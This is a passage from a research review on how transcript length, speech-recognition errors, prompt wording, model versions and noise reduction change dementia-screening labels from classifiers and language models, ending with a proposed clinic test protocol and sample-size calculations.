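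Despite its title, the paper by Mekulu and colleagues doesn't describe cutting samples at 60 seconds or compare different lengths. *Speech Paralinguistic Approach for Detecting Dementia Using Gated Convolutional Neural Network* (Rodrigues Makiuchi, Warnita and colleagues, 2020) drew on the same Pitt corpus, and the picture-description sessions it used averaged 114 seconds. The accuracy of Mekulu and colleagues' model on a single minute of speech is therefore unknown.

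Word-counting classifiers can have a similar problem, because the constant in their total z matters more when there are fewer words. For example, if the constant is +0.3 and a healthy speaker's words contribute −0.5, the total is −0.2 and the classifier labels the speaker "healthy". If half the description is missing and the words contribute −0.25, the total becomes +0.05 and the label changes to "impaired". Many programs avoid this by rescaling each transcript's values to the same overall size.

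### Corrections for length

The usual remedy for counts is to divide them by the number of words. A speaker's share of pronouns, for example, does not systematically rise or fall as the sample gets shorter, but it becomes less reliable. If each word were an independent draw, the share for someone who uses 14% pronouns would typically vary by 3.5 percentage points in 100-word samples and by 4.9 points in 50-word samples. The gap that Avetisyan and Kumar found between patients and healthy speakers was only 2.6 points.

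The type-token ratio already divides by length, so it needs a different correction. Some researchers divide by the square root of the word count or use logarithms. According to *Words by the tail*, these formulas only change the shape of the curve, and only measuring samples of a fixed size has worked.

The moving-average type-token ratio does this within a single transcript. A program calculates the ratio in a window of, say, ten words, moves the window one word at a time, and averages the results. In the example above, the average is 0.86 for both the 14-word and the 25-word versions, but the six-word version has no average because it is shorter than the window. The average also depends on the window length. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* found that published studies used windows of 17 to 100 words, so their scores aren't comparable. A classifier needs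 the same window length in use as in training, and with a 100-word window many ADReSS speakers would have no score.

Another alternative, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity, calculates how many words in a row a speaker produces before the type-token ratio falls to a set value. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of 20 learners of English in which this measure was less sensitive to length than the type-token ratio, provided the texts had at least 100 words. The average patient in ADReSS says slightly fewer than 100 words, even before the sample is shortened.

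Researchers can also cut everyone's sample to the same length. *Lexical-semantic properties of verbs and nouns used in conversation* compared people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people after cutting each conversation off near the 560th word. This made the vocabulary measures comparable, but the analysis left out four of the 16 eligible patients because they had said fewer than 500 words. A screening tool can't exclude people who say little, since they may be the most important people to detect.

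### The first 50 words

*Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Kurdi, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on shortened picture descriptions. Kurdi measured word endings, word length and verb tense in the ADReSS transcripts and found 19 measures that differed between patients and healthy speakers. For instance, patients used fewer words with suffixes and more verbs in the simple past. When Kurdi recalculated the measures from each person's first 50 words, all 19 differences kept their direction, and their sizes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those from the full transcripts.

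The high rank correlation suggests that about half a description preserves the pattern of differences between the groups. It is weaker evidence about individual labels, because all the differences could have shrunk while staying in the same order. The two sets of results also overlap, because the first 50 words are part of the full transcript and make up nearly all of it for people who said little. Even the clearest difference, in suffixes, would produce many errors if used to classify individuals. In a random pair of one patient and one healthy speaker, the patient has the lower share of suffixed words about 71% of the time.

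The closest experiment on how shortening a transcript affects an already trained text classifier is about depression. *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) tested two classifiers on 14,510 answers from a health-screening app, in which people answered several questions aloud and then filled in a depression questionnaire. Google's recogniser transcribed the answers, and the classifiers were given only the words up to a chosen point.

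AUC fell sharply for both classifiers on samples of fewer than 30 to 50 words. It stopped improving at about 250 words for a single answer and around 1,000 for a whole session. The better classifier benefited from longer answers than the weaker one did, so one minimum length may not suit every system.

Results also depended on where the words came from. In answers of 150 to 200 words, the first 60% gave an AUC 6 points lower than the last 40%. When the researchers compared the shortest and longest answers from the same session, the short ones gave better results at first. A 50-word excerpt from a long answer may therefore be less useful than a complete 50-word answer.

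The thresholds probably don't apply to dementia. The app's users were about 30 on average, they were talking about topics like work and home life, and the classifiers were of an older type than BERT. In a picture description, the order of the content may also matter. If healthy speakers tend to begin with the boy and the cookies and reach the overflowing sink later, cutting the sample early would remove one of the best signs that they are healthy. Rutowski and colleagues report AUC, sensitivity and specificity at different lengths, but not how many people's labels changed.

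### One minute, five minutes or twelve

Petti and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Speech Data Is Needed for Tracking Language Change*, studied longer samples. They collected 110 recordings of 17 public figures from decades of YouTube videos. Nine of the 17 eventually developed Alzheimer's disease. They calculated 456 language features from each full recording, from five minutes of it, and from one minute of it.

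Most features were statistically comparable or highly correlated across the three versions, though length affected some of them. Samples of a fixed length had advantages over samples of varying length, and five-minute samples tracked the disease most reliably. The study follows changes in people's language over time and doesn't assign anyone a label, so it can't show how many labels would change if a five-minute sample were cut to one minute. At the average speaking rate in Rutowski and colleagues' data, 143 words a minute, a one-minute sample would contain more words than a typical ADReSS description.

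Weiner, Angrick and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of Audio Duration on Dementia Detection Using Acoustic Features*, found that their system classified interviews with more than 200 people best when it used about 12 minutes of speech. At that length, the average share of each group labelled correctly was only 64.5%. The system used the sound of the voice and not the words, so the result doesn't show how long a transcript needs to be.

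Classifiers that analyze sound can work with much shorter samples. Rodrigues Makiuchi and colleagues trained a network to label four-second pieces of speech, then combined the labels by vote. On Japanese interviews that averaged 25 minutes, accuracy was 74.7% with four seconds of speech, 77.1% with 20 seconds, 78.1% with one minute and 80.8% with everything the person said.

The gain from longer speech is probably larger than these figures suggest, because healthy people provided 75% of the four-second pieces but only 60% of the sessions. If the figure for four seconds counts every piece, labelling every piece healthy would have matched it. The result for whole sessions is about 20 points better than labelling every session healthy. On the Pitt picture descriptions, the same kind of network labelled 65.7% of single turns and 73.1% of whole sessions correctly.

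A Mandarin competition shows a similar gap. *Exploiting Pre-Trained ASR Models for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition Through Spontaneous Speech* (2021) reports a best accuracy of 83.2% on 60-second recordings and 78.0% on six-second ones. Different models achieved these two results, but every model the researchers entered did better on the longer recordings.

### Counting flips after every utterance

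No published experiment appears to have cut dementia transcripts at test time and counted how many predicted labels changed. *Beyond surface form* shortened transcripts by summarising them, but it retrained the classifier on the summaries.

The missing experiment would be cheap. A researcher would train a classifier once on full transcripts and then score each test transcript after the first utterance, after the first two, and so on to the end. The label settles at the point after which it no longer changes. Here is an invented speaker with a threshold of 0.5:

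| Utterances kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Label | Impaired | Impaired | Healthy | Impaired | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |

This speaker's label stops changing at the fifth utterance. A cut after the third would have matched the final label only by luck, since a cut after the fourth would not have matched it. For the whole test set, the useful result is the share of speakers at each length whose label differs from their full-transcript label. The direction of these changes also matters, because an early cut might lead the classifier to label nearly everyone as impaired. Participants in the Pitt corpus averaged about 13.5 utterances, so testing 48 speakers at every length would mean scoring roughly 650 transcripts.

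Scoring the last 50 words as well as the first 50 would separate the effect of length from the effect of which part is missing. The researcher would also need to report results for people with short descriptions separately. If someone produces only three utterances, their label settles by the third at the latest, which may make the classifier look stable when there was no more text to score. A label that settles with a score of 0.49 might also have changed again if the person had kept talking.

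### When a short description is a symptom

A short picture description can be evidence of impairment. Patients with Alzheimer's disease may stop early because they can't find words or don't notice more of the picture. But if a healthy person's connection drops after 40 words, the transcript may look just like one from a patient who stopped early.

Interrupted recordings can mislead a classifier that has learned to associate short transcripts with dementia. Suppose that in a group of 100 patients and 100 healthy people, 30 patients and 10 healthy people stop before 50 words. Patients then produce 75% of the short transcripts, and a classifier can learn this link. If a faulty connection later cuts off a fifth of the remaining speakers before 50 words, 14 more patients and 18 more healthy people will have short transcripts. Patients now produce only 61% of the short transcripts, but the classifier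 still gives shortness the same weight as in training.

The true difference in length is uncertain. *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection* (2019) gives median lengths of 65 words for patients and 97 for healthy speakers in the Pitt corpus, a much wider gap than in ADReSS. But it reports 1,049 patient transcripts, while Mekulu and colleagues found 310 for the Cookie Theft picture, so the patient median may be partly based on answers to other tasks.

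Speech length doesn't explain all the other differences between patients and healthy speakers. When Kurdi adjusted for length, vocabulary, age and sex, eight of the 19 measures still differed clearly between the groups, including the share of suffixed words and use of the past tense.

People with milder impairment may say as much as healthy speakers but take longer to say it. *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very Early Mild Cognitive Impairment* found no difference in total words between people with very early MCI and healthy people describing a picture, but the MCI group spoke fewer words per minute.

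Because of that difference in speed, a time limit can cut words from one person's description but not another's. Suppose two people would each give a description of 110 words. At 130 words a minute, one of them finishes in 51 seconds. The other speaks at 90 words a minute and loses the last 20 words if the recording stops after 60 seconds. If the classifier's training recordings had the same limit, it could learn to use the missing words as evidence of impairment. If it was trained on full descriptions, it could label a slow but healthy speaker "impaired" because the recording stopped before the speaker mentioned the sink and the window.

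## Large language models as screeners

The classifiers described so far learned from labelled recordings how speech relates to diagnosis. A general-purpose language model can label a transcript without that training, given only a written instruction. This makes a screening tool easier to build, but its labels can change with the wording of the instruction, the version of the model and randomness in how the model generates text.

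The simplest approach is to ask the model for a label. *LLMCARE* (2025), for instance, tells the model to act as an expert in cognitive health and answer only "Healthy" or "AD". Direct answers have been poor. The two newest general models that Liu and colleagues tested on Pitt audio, both from 2026, were right about two-thirds of the time. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from 2025, to diagnose each ADReSS test speaker from the audio and transcript. It labelled 25 of the 48 speakers correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

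Qwen's internal representations contained more useful information than its answers showed. When Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on those representations for the same recordings, the network labelled 42 people correctly. The comparison with Qwen's direct answers isn't fair, because only the network was trained on labelled examples. But the result suggests that Qwen's weak point is the step from evidence to answer, which is a reason to ask it for something other than a diagnosis.

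### Seven ratings and a small classifier

Xu and colleagues instead asked the model to rate seven aspects of the description from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). Their prompt includes five worked examples and requires the model to quote the transcript in support of each rating. To combine the ratings, they trained one classifier for manual transcripts and another for speech recognition transcripts.

The published percentages for manual transcripts are consistent with the usual 48 test speakers. The percentages for speech recognition transcripts are consistent only with 45 speakers (22 patients and 23 healthy people), so three people are probably missing from those results.

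| Model | Manual: accuracy | Manual: missed patients / false alarms | Recognised: accuracy | Recognised: missed patients / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 85% | 5 / 2 | 84% | 5 / 2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81% | 5 / 4 | 78% | 4 / 6 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 58% | 13 / 7 | 64% | 6 / 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 63% | 10 / 8 | 51% | 12 / 10 |

With Claude's ratings, the classifier made seven mistakes on each kind of transcript, so its one-point drop comes entirely from the smaller test set. It is unknown whether the same seven people were mislabelled both times. All four models date from 2024, and the results can't be used to predict whether current models would do better or worse.

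Claude's ratings changed, even though its accuracy hardly did. On the larger set of DementiaBank recordings, the seven average ratings for healthy speakers added up to 6.2 out of 21 on manual transcripts and 7.5 on recognised ones. For the clinical group, the total rose from 12.1 to 13.0. Recognition errors therefore made both groups look worse on average, healthy speakers slightly more so. A classifier retrained on recognised text can adjust to this shift, but a clinic that had set a cut-off of 9 using manual transcripts would start flagging a healthy person whose total rose from 8.2 to 9.5.

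Xu and colleagues measured how repeatable the ratings were in people who returned for a second visit with the same diagnosis. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 would mean perfect repeatability. Claude's seven ratings had values between 0.41 and 0.55 on manual transcripts and between 0.36 and 0.45 on speech-recognition transcripts. Llama's never exceeded 0.19 on the same DementiaBank recordings, although one reached 0.56 on manual transcripts from a Wisconsin research centre. Roughly half of the variation in Claude's ratings could therefore reflect a different description on the second visit, a real decline, or inconsistent rating. Isolating inconsistent rating would require rating the same transcript repeatedly.

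Eight speech-language pathologists read Claude's explanations for ten transcripts and rated their agreement with them at an average of 3.99 out of 5. They knew each speaker's diagnosis, which may have made the explanations more convincing. One of their complaints was that Claude treated informal forms such as "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment. A transcriber who types "have to" instead of "hafta" removes the supposed sign, so the transcriber's spelling habits could lower a person's severity score.

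### Errors that the model passes over

The pathologists also found Claude too lenient about cause and sequence. Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models tend to assume causal links between events. If a patient mentions the tap and the wet floor without connecting them, the model may supply the connection itself and miss the gap in the description. When a speech recogniser tidies a sentence, someone can check the transcript against the recording, but a correction the model makes while rating leaves no such record.

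In *WATCH-SS*, Pugh, Hill and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o finds individual signs of impairment in the ADReSS transcripts. Human annotators had marked wrong or malformed words in 25 of the 590 test utterances. GPT-4o found 16 of these, but it also flagged about 133 utterances that the annotators had left unmarked, some of which may contain real errors they overlooked. For fillers, which are easier to verify, 94% of the utterances flagged by a plain keyword search contained a marked filler, compared with 62% of those flagged by GPT-4o. Pugh and colleagues built their final classifier on the simple detectors.

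### The wording of the question

Researchers word the diagnostic question very differently. *LLMCARE* reminds the model that the text is a transcription of spontaneous speech. Sun and colleagues assign the model the role of a clinical speech-language pathologist and list signs of dementia to look for, but no signs of health. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, omit the clinical framing and state that both answers are equally likely. Nobody seems to have published the easy test of running one model on the same 48 transcripts with each of these prompts and counting how many answers change. Tests of 2026 models on deliberately altered dementia transcripts also seem to be missing.

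Even the order of the answers can matter. Zhao and colleagues offer "healthy" and "impaired" as lettered options, and models often favour one letter regardless of the question. Suppose the evidence in a transcript contributes s to the log-odds of "impaired", and the model's liking for option A contributes b. Then

log-odds with "impaired" as A = s + b

log-odds with "impaired" as B = s − b

If s is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the first order gives +1.1 and the label "impaired", while the second gives −0.5 and the label "healthy". Zhao and colleagues ask in both orders and average the two scores, which cancels b, the constant bias toward a letter, and leaves s. Any bias toward one of the diagnoses remains, and it varied widely among the eight open models they tested in 2026.

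Examples in the prompt also have a large effect, but not in a predictable direction. Sun and colleagues gave Kimi-Audio, an open audio-language model from 2025, the original Pitt recordings with transcripts. The published F1 scores imply that it labelled 217 of 552 recordings impaired without examples and about 350 when the prompt included one patient and one healthy speaker, so at least 130 labels must have changed. With audio alone, on a smaller set of 237 unprocessed recordings, adding two examples reduced the number labelled impaired from 107 to about 82.

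*Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt structures. Three open models estimated the severity of dementia from 154 German clinical interviews, on a scale from 0 to 4. DeepHermes had an average error of 1.25 points when it first rated 20 features of the person's language and then estimated severity in a separate turn, and 1.44 when one prompt asked for both. Simple regression models trained on such ratings did better than any prompt, with average errors as low as about 0.8, compared with 1.11 for the best direct estimate, from Mistral 3.1.

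Mistral's direct estimates were also slightly better on Whisper's text than on manual transcripts (1.17 against 1.29). But recognition errors probably didn't cause the improvement, because the researchers had added the length of each pause in seconds to Whisper's text, while the manual transcripts followed another convention.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that people near the threshold would be most at risk of a flip. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work on 11 classification tasks in which models' answers varied less across prompts when the models were more confident.

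### Repeated runs and new versions

A language model can give two answers to an identical prompt because it draws each word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest candidate. With temperature T, each candidate's probability becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of giving a rating of 1 and a 40% chance of giving a 2. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which raises the odds in favour of 1 from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and reduces the chance of a 2 to 12%. If all seven ratings were this close, at least one would differ from its most likely value in 58% of runs at the lower temperature. Most ratings won't be this close, and the classifier that combines them may give the same label even if one rating changes by a point. Still,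 repeated runs are needed to measure how often random sampling changes the label.

Pugh and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word. They say this reduces randomness, though output from online services can still vary slightly. Zhao and colleagues avoid sampling entirely by reading the probabilities of the two answer letters, which also gives a score that shows how much more probable one answer is than the other.

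Different models can label the same transcript differently. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same prompt and the same 514 Pitt transcripts. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.465. If each model labelled about as many transcripts "dementia" as the majority vote did, any two of them disagreed on roughly a quarter of the transcripts. An update within one product line may change fewer labels than a switch between companies, but a clinic can only find out by rerunning old transcripts. Xu and colleagues named dated versions of the commercial models they tested, so the same versions can be tested again for as long as the company keeps them available.

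### Cues that suggest dementia to a model

Peled-Cohen and colleagues also looked for the cues behind these judgements. GPT-4o marked 38 yes-or-no features in each transcript, such as whether the speaker mentions the girl. The researchers then used these features in three logistic regressions, which predicted the majority vote of the three models, the majority vote of lay readers (27 people, ten per transcript), and the clinical diagnosis. Each regression weight is the change in the log-odds of a "dementia" label associated with a feature when the others stay the same. A dash means that the feature had no clear effect.

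| Feature | Models | Lay readers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, non-specific language | +2.96 | +0.57 | +1.09 |
| Many disfluencies | +2.17 | – | – |
| Criticises the characters | +1.81 | – | – |
| Mentions the girl | −1.82 | −0.57 | −1.17 |
| Mentions the boy | −1.54 | – | – |
| Rich vocabulary | −1.47 | – | – |
| Mostly short sentences | – | −0.57 | +0.60 |

The weights suggest which edits would flip a model's label. For example, a model might give a patient's halting description log-odds of +1.5 for "dementia", a probability of 82%. If a speech recogniser removes the disfluencies and nothing else changes, the log-odds fall by 2.17 to −0.67, the probability drops to 34%, and the model misses the patient. Losing every mention of the girl would multiply a healthy speaker's odds of "dementia" by about six.

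These are predictions, since the researchers didn't edit any transcripts. GPT-4o also supplied both the features and one of the three votes, which may make the models' judgements look more orderly than they are. The prediction about disfluencies has some further support. The models disagreed with both the readers and the diagnosis on 88 transcripts, and they labelled as "healthy" all of those that were free of certain language difficulties, such as hesitation or disfluency. The three models, all from 2024, found 60% of the 283 people with a diagnosis, and about 70% of their mistakes were missed patients.

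The lay readers did slightly worse, finding 57%, and they took short sentences as a sign of health, although the diagnoses linked short sentences to dementia. When asked afterwards what had guided them, 10 of the 18 who answered named repeated ideas, which had no clear effect on their labels. A model's written explanation can be equally unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that the rationales were sometimes invented or inconsistent.

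*CogBench* (2025) describes two mistakes that fit the same pattern. A model labelled a person impaired despite a perfect MMSE score, citing a last sentence that broke off at "and the child is...". It missed another person's impairment because the speech was fluent. An app that stops recording mid-sentence would routinely produce transcripts with cut-off endings like the first person's.

### Giving the model the recording

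Much of the useful evidence for an audio-language model still seems to come from the words, although the model can in principle use information in the audio that a transcript leaves out. When Wang and colleagues trained a small network on Qwen2.5-Omni's internal representations, the AUC on ADReSS was 0.63 with audio alone and 0.89 with audio and transcript. A related text-only model reached 0.85. Transcript errors could therefore still change the labels that such a tool assigns, and so could the way it processes the sound.

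Sun and colleagues tested this with the two versions of the Pitt recordings that DementiaBank distributes, the originals and copies with reduced background noise. Both versions contain the same speakers and words. The researchers tried five audio-language models. Qwen2-Audio labelled nearly everyone healthy and Audio Flamingo 3 labelled nearly everyone impaired, so they continued with Kimi-Audio. The table shows Kimi-Audio's results when the prompt contained no examples. The counts are calculated from the published F1 scores, and one patient seems to be missing from the noise-reduced runs.

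| Input | Recordings | Patients labelled impaired, of 309 | Healthy people labelled impaired, of 243 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Original | 189 | 64 | 67% |
| Audio | Noise-reduced | 269 | 160 | 64% |
| Audio and transcript | Original | 167 | 50 | 65% |
| Audio and transcript | Noise-reduced | 288 | 208 | 59% |

With audio alone, Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell by three points, but at least 176 labels flipped, 32% of the total. With the transcript added, at least 279 labels flipped, just over half, even though the text didn't change with the noise. With both inputs, the model labelled 86% of healthy recordings impaired. The 237 ADReSSo recordings also exist with and without noise reduction, and with audio alone the number labelled impaired similarly rose from 107 to 175.

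Sun and colleagues attribute the drift to the way noise reduction alters speech, but they didn't identify which alteration was responsible. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests why so many labels can change in the same direction. They switched off 0.5% of the units in one part of Kimi-Audio's network, choosing units that were more active for healthy speakers. Among the healthy people the model had labelled correctly, 88% of the labels changed to "impaired", compared with 16% when they switched off random units. Most of the effect was a general shift towards one answer. A change in sound quality that affected the same small part of the network could cause a similar shift, but nobody has tested this.

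Noise reduction also affects classifiers trained on sound. Sun and colleagues trained one on each version of the Pitt data and tested it on the Lu corpus, 56 Cookie Theft recordings from a separate collection. Training on the original recordings gave the best macro-F1, 0.745. When they applied one of five noise-reduction programs to the training data, processing the test recordings in the same way improved results, but they mostly stayed below those from the original recordings. Misclassifying one more person in the Lu corpus lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, so the ranking of the five programs means little.

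## Testing and running a screening tool in a clinic

The ADReSS test set has equal numbers of patients and healthy people, but most people who take a screening test in practice are healthy. Even a small rise in the share of healthy people labelled impaired can therefore produce a large number of false alarms.

### False alarms among 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of them impaired, with the classifier that Kang and colleagues tested. Its sensitivity was 83.3% on manual transcripts and 95.8% on recognised ones, and its specificity was 91.7% and 79.2%. The share of positive results that are correct is

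correct positives / (correct positives + false alarms)

where the correct positives are sensitivity × 100 and the false alarms are (1 − specificity) × 900.

| | Manual transcripts | Recognised transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people detected | 83 | 96 |
| Impaired people missed | 17 | 4 |
| Healthy people labelled impaired | 75 | 188 |
| All positive results | 158 | 283 |
| Positive results that are correct | 53% | 34% |

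With recognised transcripts, the clinic would detect about 12 more impaired people and send about 112 more healthy people for follow-up (each figure is rounded separately), or about nine extra false alarms for each extra patient found. That might be acceptable if the follow-up is a ten-minute memory test, but not if it is a brain scan. In the ADReSS test set, 91% of positive results were correct on manual transcripts and 82% on recognised ones. Balanced test sets such as this one therefore greatly overstate the precision to expect in screening.

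This calculation is only an illustration based on 48 people. The classifier mislabelled two of the 24 healthy people with manual transcripts and five with recognised ones, so one more mistake would add about 37 false alarms per 1,000 people screened. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20 to 230 false alarms per 1,000 with manual transcripts and about 80 to 360 with recognised ones. Sensitivity would probably be lower in a clinic, where more of the impaired people would have MCI.

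Changing from manual to recognised transcripts would flip about 133 of the 1,000 labels, or 13%, compared with 17% in the test set. The rate is lower because the clinic screens mostly healthy people, whose labels flipped less often than those of patients. An overall flip rate can't be applied to a clinic with a different mix of people, so testers have to count flips separately for healthy people and patients.

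### A test protocol

A manufacturer or clinic could measure the effect of transcript changes on its own tool in six steps.

1. Freeze the classifier, its threshold and the program that cleans the text, and record the recogniser's version and settings. Choose the classifier before the test, not afterwards from the best of several runs. The best run of Liu and colleagues' system labelled about four more people correctly than an average run.
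2. Record people like those the clinic will screen, using its own microphones and speaking tasks. In the German PARLO recordings, Braun and colleagues found the lowest word error rates in story reading and picture description, so results from these tasks may be too favourable for a tool that also uses short answers.
3. Make two transcripts of each recording, one with the recogniser and one typed by a trained person who doesn't know the diagnosis. Score both with the frozen classifier, and count the flips in each direction. Keep the scores as well as the labels.
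4. Apply realistic changes one at a time, at stated levels. For example, add room noise to the audio at three volumes before recognition, remove runs of 5, 10 and 20 consecutive words, stop the recording after 30 and 60 seconds, and include or exclude the interviewer's words. Repeat any random change about 20 times with different random choices.
5. Record the same people again a week or two later, and count how many labels differ between the two recordings.
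6. Report the flips by diagnosis, sex, accent and language, with the number of people in each group.

The repeat recordings provide a baseline for judging the other label changes. Suppose manual transcripts of the two recordings give different labels for 12% of people, while replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changes the label for only 5%. Ordinary variation in what people say would then affect the labels more than transcription does, and a better speech recogniser would do little to make them more consistent. The baseline is imperfect because people may describe the picture better the second time.

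The protocol also needs controls for cues unrelated to language. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on only the silent parts of five collections of clinical speech, none of them about dementia. On a collection of people with and without dysarthria, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.90 using silence, compared with 0.87 using full recordings. But that collection has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. A stuttering collection provides better evidence. It has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers to predict where each recording was made. These reached an F1 of 0.89 using silence, compared with 0.85 using full recordings. If a clinic recorded patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could learn to tell the rooms apart.

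For a tool that reads transcripts, the equivalent control is to send only the silent parts of each recording to the speech recogniser and score any text it returns. If those scores separate patients from healthy people, the cause must be the room, the equipment or the pattern of text the recogniser invents.

A second control is to compare the tool with a very simple classifier. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, reached up to 73% accuracy on ADReSS using only word count and age. A complex classifier that does only slightly better may have learned little more than how much each person said.

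### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed to estimate a flip rate p to within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a flip rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or 457 people. With 48 people, the margin would be about 6 points, so the test could hardly distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 1% or 10%. A higher flip rate requires a larger sample for the same margin, so if the true rate were 17%, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the test would need more than 1,300 people.

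These numbers apply to each group that needs its own estimate. To measure flips in impaired and healthy people separately, a researcher would need 457 of each. At a prevalence of 10%, finding enough impaired people would mean screening about 4,570. Recruiting through memory clinics would be quicker, but those patients would probably have clearer symptoms and larger margins than people found by screening.

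Several recordings from one person don't count as several people, because someone close to the threshold may flip every time. The required number of recordings rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of recordings per person and r is the correlation between flips in the same person. With two recordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so the test needs about 685 recordings from 343 people.

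For an accent or language with few available speakers, a smaller test can at least rule out a high flip rate. If there are no flips among 59 people, the true rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. With even one flip, 59 people would be too few to support that conclusion.

### Larger errors for healthy people

Braun and colleagues' 2025 study shows why results need to be reported by diagnosis. It used the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT), a German screening test with nine short tasks, such as naming objects and recalling them later. The examiner scores each task by the time taken or the number of objects missed. The total, adjusted for age and IQ, runs from 0 to 27, where 0 to 4 means no impairment, 5 to 8 means MCI, and 9 or more means dementia.

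Whisper transcribed seven spoken tasks performed by 158 people at a memory clinic in Nuremberg, and a program scored the tasks from the transcripts. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the examiners' scores overall. The correlation was 0.82 for people with dementia and 0.78 for people with mild cognitive impairment, but only 0.51 for people without impairment.

Whisper's worst results for unimpaired people came from a task in which people quickly read out a sequence of letters. The word error rate was 105% for unimpaired people and 63% for people with dementia, the opposite of the pattern in picture descriptions. Unimpaired people read the letters faster and more fluently, which caused Whisper to insert repetitions they hadn't said. The correlation with the examiners' scores was 0.18 for unimpaired people and 0.75 for people with dementia.

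The program's handling of failures also favoured the impaired groups. If it found no valid letter or number in the transcript, it counted this as no response and entered the maximum time of 60 seconds. That is about right for someone who struggled through the full minute, but 40 seconds too long for a healthy person who finished in 20.

Recognition errors explain only part of the difference between groups. Even with manual transcripts, the correlation was 0.70 for unimpaired people and 0.87 for people with dementia, and correlations tend to be lower when everyone in a group has a similar score. The drop in correlation from manual to recognised transcripts is a fairer measure of the effect of recognition errors. It was 0.19 for unimpaired people and 0.05 for people with dementia.

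Braun and colleagues then adapted the method to individual tasks. For the letters, they replaced Whisper with a recogniser that used a grammar of expected answers, which raised the correlation for unimpaired people on that task from 0.18 to 0.91. Together with changes to two other tasks, this raised the overall correlation to 0.87 and the correlation for unimpaired people to 0.68. They designed the changes after studying errors in the same 158 people, so the gain for new patients would probably be smaller.

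Evidence also supports reporting results by sex. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, fine-tuned BERT on one transcript from each of 290 Pitt participants. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier is at different levels of sensitivity. On average, this area differed by 0.055 between men and women, and by 0.068 after the researchers balanced the sample. In a second collection, of interviews, the difference was 0.152 before balancing and 0.102 after. The results table doesn't show which sex had the higher score.

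This is better evidence of unequal performance than Novikova's much smaller comparison. However, the very low p-values again come from repeated runs on the same people. To reduce the difference, Sheng and colleagues trained one model to detect dementia and another to detect gender, then switched off the weights most affected by gender. This narrowed the gap in false-alarm rates but slightly lowered dementia detection.

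### Correcting scores that Whisper distorts

A screening tool can produce more accurate scores even if some recognition errors remain. In *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to correct the SKT scores of the same 158 people. Each network learned to predict the examiner's score from Whisper's internal representation of the sound and the score calculated from the transcript. The researchers tested each network on people who weren't in its training data.

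The errors below are root mean square errors, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Task | Whisper model | Word error rate | Error from transcript alone | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols | Small | 103% | 12.9 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Counting symbols | Large | 123% | 8.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Reading letters | Large | 77% | 5.9 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
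| Recalling objects | Large | 38% | 0.84 objects | 0.76 objects |
| Recognising objects | Large | 32% | 2.1 objects | 1.6 objects |

The correction helped most in the counting task, where some people counted silently and Whisper filled the pauses with invented text. The larger Whisper model made more word errors in this task but produced a better score, because the score depends only on when the person says the last valid number.

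Correction helped little where the transcript already gave a good score, and it could do harm. When the large Whisper model transcribed the object-naming task, correction lowered the correlation with the examiners' adjusted scores from 0.98 to 0.90. A clinic should therefore correct transcripts only for tasks where testing shows that it helps.

The error in the total SKT score fell from 2.2 to 1.7 points with the large model. Part of this gain is unrelated to transcription, because the network also learned to estimate the results of two manual tasks that a recording can't capture.

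An error of 1.7 points is still large compared with the MCI range, which covers only four scores. If the errors are roughly normally distributed around zero, someone whose true total is 4 has about a 39% chance of getting a corrected total above 4.5, which rounds to MCI. For someone with a true total of 2, the chance is about 7%.

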